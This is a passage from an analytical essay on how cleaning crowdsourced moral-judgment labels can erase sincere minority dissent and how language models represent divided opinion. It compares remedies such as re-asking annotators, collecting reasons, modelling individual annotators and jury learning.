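The history of these reversals suggests that arguments, personal experience and politics drove most of the change. Rosenfeld considers two main explanations for the change in attitudes toward gay rights. Gay and lesbian Americans came out in large numbers in the 1990s, and people with a gay or lesbian friend were more likely to support their rights. The sudden fall in hostility also coincided with Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign, in which he promised to support gay rights. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from surveys and timing, and people who were already tolerant may be more likely to have openly gay friends. But neither explanation depends on people learning from a poll that a minority view existed.

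Comparing the strength of the two sides would not have predicted the outcome either. Opponents of gay rights had more money and better-established organisations, and as late as 2008 many scholars thought same-sex marriage was unlikely to succeed in the United States in the near future.

Recording the Germantown protest as moral data would reduce it to four labels of "wrong" and leave out the signers' arguments. In the modernised text of Empire and American Religion's *Germantown Protest* (2026), the four signers ask whether their readers would want to be sold into slavery. They argue that people who buy stolen men are no better than those who steal them, and that slaves have as much right to fight for their freedom as their masters have to keep them enslaved. They also ask to be shown where Christians were given permission to do such things.

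Labels thus mostly record moral change, and deleting them would not have stopped it. A trained model may affect moral change, because it answers people who are still making up their minds. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) notes that people increasingly go to language models for moral advice. If millions of users read in a model's answers that no one objects to a practice, the people who do object may find it harder to get others to listen.

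### What a model trained on cleaned labels loses

With the 18% cut-off, cleaning would have lowered a model's estimate of support for same-sex marriage in 1988 from about 12% to nearly zero. This would not affect a program that acts only on the most probable answer. It would matter if a developer wanted a chatbot to mention disagreement, or refer a decision to a person, whenever the model's estimate of dissent exceeds 10%. On same-sex marriage in 1988, a model trained on all the labels would trigger this safeguard and one trained on cleaned labels would not. On interracial marriage in 1958, neither would, because the minority was only 4%. Under such a rule, cleaning removes the safeguard only for minorities between 10% and 18%.

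Models can learn something about annotators' disagreement even from data that leave it out. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on three collections of social media posts labelled for offensiveness or hate speech. One kind of classifier was trained on only a single combined label for each post. It was still less confident in that label when more annotators had disagreed, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45.

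This is likely because combined labels are inconsistent across similar disputed posts. Error detectors flag low-confidence labels, so cleaning such a dataset would remove many of the disputed posts and much of the remaining evidence that people disagree.

Anand and colleagues then trained a second model to predict each annotator's label from the post and the annotator's identity. Overall, this model was more confident about labels that matched the majority. But on posts where the first classifier had given the combined label less than 50% confidence, it was more confident about the outvoted annotators' labels. The majority had called one of these posts, a joke about a gunman in a Texas church, inoffensive. The researchers read some of these posts and judged that the minority was right. They thought the minority was wrong in another set of examples, where the first classifier was confident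 of the majority label and the second model gave the minority label a probability below 10%.

This is good evidence that outvoted labels can be worth learning from, but weaker evidence about rare views. The posts averaged between two and five annotators, so an outvoted annotator may well hold the view most people hold. If most people find jokes about mass shootings offensive, a model will learn this from other posts and assign a low probability to a majority label of "not offensive".

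Keeping every label did not guarantee that the model learned the disagreement either. In two of the collections, it became confident of only one answer on more than half of the disputed posts. In the third, it did so on more than three quarters, perhaps because each annotator had labelled only about 17 posts, too few for the model to learn what any one person thought.

### Language models and divided opinion

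Russo and colleagues tested how well trained language models reproduce moral disagreement. They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, taken from the same Reddit forum that Hendrycks and colleagues used. Because language models train on Reddit, they had a model rewrite each post as a plain account of the dilemma, and kept only the rewrites that the model no longer identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

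Each language model gave as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, and the gap between them is the difference in their shares of "acceptable" verdicts. If 60% of people judged an act acceptable and the model did so in 90% of its answers, the gap is 0.30. The average gap was 0.25 for OpenAI's models, 0.28 for Anthropic's, and 0.22 for a panel that combined the answers of several models.

The models came close to human opinion when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models, the same gap as if a model gave one verdict 84% of the time on a question that split people evenly. Even the best models often settled on a single answer, usually "acceptable".

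Some of this pattern follows from the measure. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agreed and 0.50 when they split evenly. The dilemmas were spread almost evenly across levels of agreement, so such a model would average about 0.25, no worse than OpenAI's models did. A small gap at high agreement also doesn't show that a model represents the few who dissent, since leaving out 5% of people adds only 0.05 to the gap. The study therefore shows that these models represented large minorities badly, but it provides little evidence about small ones.

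The models' reasons were also narrower than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

None of this shows that label cleaning was the cause. The researchers did not vary the cleaning of the training data, and a model may be one-sided because its developers trained it to give clear answers, or because they used majority labels throughout. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

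### Arguments that a model has already read

Defenders of cleaning have a strong reply to premise 4. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of books and websites, a stage called pretraining, and only later trains on labels or preference data. The Germantown protest and *On Liberty* are both freely available online. On this view, a model pretrained on them learns the case against slavery, and the case for listening to dissenters, far better than it could from any number of labels, so deleting four labels out of a hundred removes almost nothing it has not already learned.

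For well-documented views, the reply is largely right about what information the model contains, but less convincing about how the model uses it. Later training mainly affects how much a view influences the model's answers, not whether the model can describe it. A model may be able to set out the arguments for a minority position when a user asks for them, and still leave the position out when another user asks whether an act is wrong. If developers then train it with a reward model that has learned only from majority preferences, mentioning the minority objection earns no reward.

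Russo and colleagues' results fit this distinction. The models had been trained on a great deal of Reddit, including the forum in question, but they still gave lopsided verdicts on dilemmas that divided people evenly. The researchers then gave a model a set of values to reason from, freshly sampled from those people mention in dilemmas on the same topic. This improved agreement with human opinion by 64.3% and increased the diversity of the values by 13.1%. The model evidently could reason from other values but did not do so by default. However, part of the improvement must come from the information in the prompt, since the sampled values showed what people care about.

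The reply also works less well for some systems. A small classifier that screens posts for a website may have learned language from a large body of text, but it cannot set out an argument, and its output depends heavily on the labels. A very new moral view may also hardly appear in books or on websites yet. A few labels might be the only sign of it in the training data, although they would show only that somebody objects, not why.

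Even a model that keeps every label and weights each view by its support may be badly wrong about morality. Trained on representative labels from 1958, it would have put the probability that interracial marriage is acceptable at about 4%. That figure accurately reflects what Americans thought at the time, but it gives far too little weight to a view that was right.

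## Ways to remove mistakes and keep dissent

A dataset builder cannot tell slips from dissent using texts and labels alone. Removing the slips while keeping the dissent requires more information, such as a second answer from the same annotator, the annotator's reason, their guess about how other people will answer, or a record of who gave each label. Builders can also change what they do with a flagged label. These remedies differ in cost and in whether they protect a lone dissenter, whose view no other annotator in the dataset shares.

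### Asking the same person again

The most direct check is to put the question to the same annotator a second time. Suppose 4% of annotators sincerely think a practice is acceptable, the other 96% think it is wrong, and everybody slips on 2% of labels at random. The probability that an "acceptable" label is sincere is

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.98}{0.04 \times 0.98 + 0.96 \times 0.02} \approx 0.67$$

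If the same person gives the same label again, and slips are independent, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.98^2}{0.04 \times 0.98^2 + 0.96 \times 0.02^2} \approx 0.99$$

The builder needs to repeat the question only for the unusual labels. Out of 10,000 labels on this practice, about 584 would be "acceptable", 392 of them sincere and 192 slips. After a second round, about 384 of the sincere labels and 4 of the slips would remain.

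Two studies of the stability of moral judgments suggest that 2% is too low for hard questions. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and repeated them six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of the verdicts moved to the other side of the scale, ranging from 8% to 20% by dilemma. The average reversal was 3.6 points on a seven-point scale, so the reversals were not just small shifts around the midpoint.

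In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Participants changed their answers to these repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

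If people slipped independently on about 7.6% of their answers, the reversal rate would be 14%. The table gives the probability that a dissenting label is sincere at this slip rate, including for a much rarer view.

| Share who dissent | Slip rate | One label | Same label twice | Same label three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 4% | 7.6% | 34% | 86% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 71% | 99% |

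Repeating the question can therefore distinguish even a view held by one person in a thousand from a mistake, but it takes three answers instead of two. The figures overstate how often matching labels are sincere if people repeat their slips. Someone who overlooks the word "not" may overlook it again, and if half of all slips recur, two matching labels in the first row are sincere only about 80% of the time. Rewording the item slightly for the second round should make repeated slips less likely.

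Not every reversal is a slip. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that participants who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. In a third round, people who had reversed a verdict had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Slips would produce this pattern, since a person who slips in the second round returns to their real view in the third, but so would indecision. In the kidney study, answers were less stable when participants found a comparison difficult, and slightly less stable when they took longer over it. This suggests that at least some people were undecided rather than careless. An undecided annotator's second answer doesn't reveal a settled view, because there isn't one, so a builder should keep both answers.

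The second answer is not always the better one either. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become tired, and the researchers could not tell which from the choices alone.

How the builder repeats the question can change the answer. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 people judged dilemmas from Reddit, then judged them again a few minutes later. In the control group, who learned nothing about other people's views, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or became less confident. When people learned that most others disagreed with them, 27.3% of judgments weakened. The control figure may be low because people remembered their first answers, and people in a minority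 may have been more likely to waver anyway. Even so, a builder who tells annotators that their labels look unusual will probably talk some sincere dissenters out of their views. It is safer to wait a week or more, mix the flagged items with ordinary ones, and say nothing about the majority.

Asking annotators the same question again protects a lone dissenter better than most remedies, because nobody else has to agree. But the builder has to reach the same annotators again, and many don't come back. In the kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three sessions. Deleting the labels of everyone who fails to return would discard dissent whether or not it was sincere.

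### Asking for reasons

Asking annotators to explain their labels can expose mistakes that asking them to label the same item again would miss. For example, an annotator might mark a seller who didn't warn the buyer about failing brakes as "acceptable." They have misread the text if they explain that the seller gave a warning, but they are dissenting if they explain that buyers should inspect what they buy.

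Weber-Genzel and colleagues built VariErr around annotators' explanations for their labels. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. Later, they reviewed all the reasons for each pair, without names, and judged whether each made sense for its label. Annotators still accepted 1,712 of the 1,933 reasons they had written themselves (89%), while a majority of the other annotators accepted 1,601 (83%).

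Agreement on the original labels was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that the annotators who assigned them had rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead removed labels that the other annotators had rejected. Much of the disagreement therefore remained after annotators corrected their own labels, and letting their peers decide removed more of it.

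Annotators sometimes disagreed with their peers about which of their own labels were mistakes. One text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. An annotator decided that this contradicted a price of up to $5, then rejected that reasoning when reviewing it, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. On moral questions, a dataset builder who wants to protect a lone dissenter should leave the final decision to the annotator who gave the label. Peers can still help if they judge only whether the reason fits the text and the label. For example, a meat-eater can see that "animals suffer" is a reason for calling meat-eating wrong without agreeing that it is wrong.

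Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether programs could find the labels that their authors had rejected. There were 129 of these among 878 labels, counting each label once per sentence pair. Each method ranked the labels from most to least suspicious.

| Ranking method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Low average confidence during training | 24 |
| Few annotators gave the label | 42 |
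| GPT-4, after reading the reasons | 46 |
| Other annotators rejected the reasons | 47 |

The methods that tracked a model through training did little better than chance. Roughly half of the 100 labels they ranked as most likely to be errors were valid labels on sentence pairs with more than one valid answer, so deleting all 100 would have removed more valid variation than errors. Newer language models would probably beat GPT-4, but GPT-4's score also depended on being given the annotators' reasons.

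The best overall ranking put the labels with the fewest supporters first and used the training record to break ties. It worked because labels that only one annotator gave were often mistakes in this dataset. On moral data, the same ranking would put the labels of lone dissenters at the top of the list of suspected errors.

Collecting written reasons for labels takes a lot of time. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes of combined work per sentence pair. Asking for reasons also favours people who write well, and a careless worker can have a language model invent one. But a reason records the argument behind a minority judgment, which Mill wanted people to hear and which a label alone leaves out.

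### Predicting each annotator's answers

If a dataset records who gave each label, a program can look for labels that don't fit that person's usual judgments. Jinadu and Ding's separate outputs may have done this.

*Dealing with Disagreements* compared several ways of predicting each person's answers on the same Gab posts that Jinadu and Ding used. Training a separate model for each annotator worked worst, because some annotators had labelled few posts. The best design had one shared language model with a separate output for each annotator. A majority vote of these outputs predicted the majority label with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. F1 has a maximum of 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The shared model took only about two minutes longer to train, and the spread of its outputs tracked disagreement among annotators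 better than an ordinary model's confidence did.

The advantage disappeared on the emotion data. Of the 82 annotators, 29 had supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present, so there was almost no data for training their outputs.

Mokhberian, who had removed disagreement as noise in the 2022 study of moral tags, later worked on this problem. The model in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) represents each text $x$ as a list of numbers $e(x)$ and each annotator $a$ as a list $f(a)$ of the same length. It adds them,

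$$g(x,a) = e(x) + f(a)$$

and passes the result to a classifier that all annotators share. Training also moves two annotators' lists closer together when they give a text the same label. An annotator with few labels can thus benefit from what the model has learned about similar people. The table gives F1 scores for predicting individual labels, with every annotator counting equally.

| Dataset | Same prediction for everyone | Separate outputs | Shared classifier |
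|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Ironic replies | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

Separate outputs did worse than ignoring the annotators' identities, because most annotators in these datasets had labelled only a few dozen or a couple of hundred texts. The shared classifier also narrowed the accuracy gap between dissenters and other annotators. On the offensive tweets, the gap between the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority and everyone else was 14 percentage points when the model gave everyone the same prediction, and 7 points with the shared classifier.

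Ren and colleagues applied the idea to their dataset of tweets about moral values, of which each annotator had labelled about a seventh on average. Giving the model a separate set of weights for each annotator raised the F1 score for individual labels from 62.6 to 72.8. The gains were largest for authority and purity, where agreement was low. A simpler model, which learned only how strongly each person leaned towards each answer, scored 66.8. It did about as well when the researchers replaced these learned leanings with a count of how often each person used each label. Some of the improvement therefore comes from capturing people's general habits, such as tagging few tweets as moral, rather than their views on particular cases.

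These models can find slips only if they have enough labels from an annotator on the same subject. An occasional "acceptable" from someone who has condemned the same practice fifty times is probably a slip, but a single label from a person with no other labels on the subject could be a slip or a sincere judgment. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that they did not solve the problem of separating noise from natural disagreement.

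### Predicting the views of groups

When each person has provided few labels, developers can pool labels from similar people. *When the Majority is Wrong* does this for offensive comments with two models. One predicts which group a comment targets. The other uses a description of a reader to predict how offensive that reader would find the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. Together they estimate how offensive members of the targeted group would find the comment. This method needs annotators' demographic information or their answers to a short survey, but it doesn't need a record of which labels came from the same person.

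With both kinds of information, the average error fell from 0.88 to 0.69 for predicting a person's rating, and from 0.76 to 0.59 for predicting the average rating by members of the targeted group. The weakest step was identifying the target, since the first model found exactly the right groups for 58 of 100 comments and at least one right group for 81.

Asking annotators about their race, religion and sexuality also threatens their privacy, and detailed answers could identify them. The researchers found that three facts were nearly as useful as the full demographic description: an annotator's race, which kinds of social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. They warn against treating a group as if it had one opinion, and recommend using the predictions to decide where to collect more labels or consult the people affected.

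This method protects dissenters whose view correlates with a characteristic that the developer has recorded. If a vegetarian has the same recorded characteristics as a hundred meat-eaters, the model predicts the meat-eaters' answer for them. The idea of a targeted group also fits insults better than many other moral questions. Animals cannot label whether eating them is acceptable, and people on both sides of a dispute may claim to speak for those it affects.

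Another approach groups annotators using only their labels. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured how often each pair of annotators agreed and sorted the annotators into clusters, usually three. They then trained a model to predict each cluster's majority label. This method needs only anonymous identifiers and some texts that several people have labelled. Across 13 hate-speech datasets, the average F1 score was 73.9 for one version of the cluster model and 61.2 for a model trained on overall majority labels.

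But Belay and colleagues also scored the results against majority labels, so these gains show better prediction of the majority. A lone dissenter can be outvoted within a cluster and again when the clusters vote. In one dataset, 11 annotators formed clusters of three, three and five. If one person in a cluster of three disagrees with the other two about a text, that person's answer never reaches the model.

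Very small groups remain hard to model because they supply so few relevant labels. Suppose that four annotators share an unusual view about a practice, each labels 20 items, and one item in a hundred is about the practice. On average, the four will supply 0.8 labels on it, so the dataset may well contain no trace of their view. The usual safeguards against overfitting make this worse. The 2023 model, for example, includes a penalty that keeps each $f(a)$ small unless the labels support a larger one, so it predicts that a person with few labels will answer much like everybody else. That is a sensible default when there is little data, but it gives the wrong prediction for a new dissenter.

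### Asking people to predict others' answers

A minority can be right because it knows something the majority does not. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, proposed a way to find such cases. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" answer is the one that more people give than the group predicted.

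The best-known example of the "surprisingly popular" rule is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect others to get it wrong. "No" therefore receives more votes than people predicted, and the rule selects it even if most people vote yes. On questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

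Suppose that 30% of annotators call a practice acceptable and that, on average, they expected 20% to do so. "Wrong" wins the vote with 70%, but annotators expected it to get 80%, so "acceptable" is the surprisingly popular answer. This could be evidence that the practice is acceptable. Suppose everyone knows that 30% of people would say "acceptable" if the practice were acceptable, and only 10% if it were wrong. People who think the two possibilities are equally likely will predict 20%, so a result of 30% points to the practice being acceptable.

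The reasoning assumes that people's answers vary with the moral truth and that people know roughly how they vary. Both assumptions are doubtful for moral questions. If people instead learned their verdicts from their parents, a surprising vote shows only that they misjudged public opinion. This can easily happen when opinion is changing, because people's impressions are out of date. A view gaining support would then be surprisingly popular whether it was right or wrong.

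The "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that is more common than people expected, can also favour repugnant views. If 4% of annotators accept slavery and people expected only 1%, the rule picks "acceptable". In 1958, 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage, and their view would have won only if people had expected even fewer to hold it. With five annotators per item, one dissenter makes up 20% of the vote, so the result would depend heavily on chance.

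Annotators' predictions of how others will answer may be more useful for checking individual labels. An annotator who marks the seller "acceptable" and expects nearly everyone to agree has probably misread the text. One who expects hardly anyone to agree knows that the view is unusual, which is a sign of sincere dissent. This check would help identify even a lone dissenter, but it would not catch misclicks, because a person who meant to click "wrong" would also predict that few people would choose "acceptable".

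### Changing the cleaning procedure

A builder can also adjust the cleaning program itself. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) presents a version of confident learning for labels that are less reliable for some groups than for others. The method trains a separate model on each group's data and calculates thresholds within each group. Li and colleagues report that it found biased labels in hate-speech data better than competing methods did.

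Whether separate thresholds would protect dissent depends on how the builder draws the groups. In group A of the four-group example, 900 annotators said "wrong" and 100 said "acceptable". Suppose all 100 dissenters come from a community of 125, whose other 25 members said "wrong". A separate threshold for that community would keep the 100 dissenting labels but flag the other 25. Separate thresholds also give no added protection to a lone dissenter within a group.

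Separate thresholds for each topic would do more harm than good. In group D, where 60 people said "wrong" and 40 said "acceptable", the threshold for "wrong" would fall from 0.82 to 0.60, which the majority's 60% just reaches. The method would then flag all 40 dissenting labels, which it did not flag under the common threshold. Across the four groups it would flag 244 labels instead of 204, the same result as flagging every label that differs from the model's top choice.

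Sending flagged labels to people for review instead of deleting them is a more dependable change, because a mistaken flag then wastes a few minutes of work but doesn't remove the label. Zhu and colleagues' reviewers, for example, rejected most of the corrections they checked. But reviewers who hold the majority view may just confirm the majority's answer. They should look for signs of a slip or a misreading, and leave a label alone if their only objection is that they disagree with it.

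The models of individual annotators could help choose what people review. In the Gab experiment, average uncertainty was 0.170 for predictions that missed the majority label and 0.049 for those that matched it, on a scale that runs to 0.25. *Dealing with Disagreements* therefore suggests sending uncertain posts to human moderators, and *When the Majority is Wrong* suggests doing the same when the targeted group's predicted view differs from the majority's. Neither method would reliably flag a post with a lone dissenter, because that person's view barely affects the predictions.

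Builders can also correct labels partially, as Jinadu and Ding do with the parameter $\psi$, but the safest policy is to keep the original labels in the dataset and store the suggested corrections beside them, each with the program's score, the reviewer's decision and the date. Storage costs little, and anyone who later doubts the cleaning can reverse it, so no dissenting label is permanently lost. However, a label that no model trains on has no influence until somebody restores it.

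Developers should also test models on labels that nobody has cleaned or combined. Ren and colleagues' most detailed model was the best at predicting individual labels but substantially worse than the simpler models at predicting combined ones. A developer who tested only on combined labels would have rejected it. Since uncleaned labels also include accidental errors, a good compromise is to ask annotators again about the labels in the test set and to report accuracy separately for the people who most often disagree with the majority.

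### Spam and repugnant views

Any method that protects unusual labels also protects some that nobody wants. Mokhberian and colleagues added invented annotators to their data. Some always gave the majority's answer, and others always gave a different one. The model learned to represent the two groups very differently, so it can detect a pattern of dissent. But the invented dissenters held no views, and the model represented them as it would a real minority. The researchers warn that a coordinated, malicious minority could gain influence over such a model.

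Repeating a question does not catch a troll who gives the same false answer every time. Attention checks can catch careless workers without relying on contested moral views. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's first round, 67 of 461 people failed an attention check. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier kidney study, used as its check a patient whose life a transplant would shorten by a decade, on the assumption that no attentive person would give that patient the kidney. This is a moral assumption, but a very safe one. Requiring workers to mark meat-eating "acceptable" would be a bad attention check, because it would exclude attentive vegetarians.

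A sincere supporter of slavery would pass the attention checks, give the same label a week later and explain it clearly, so excluding that label takes a moral judgment. If the data will shape how a chatbot behaves, the developer can state that judgment and the reason for it in a written policy, and keep the original label in the record. Mokhberian and colleagues describe a way to make such choices explicit, called jury learning, in which developers specify the kinds of people whose judgments a classifier should reflect. Developers are still responsible for choosing the jury, but other people can see the choice and object to it.
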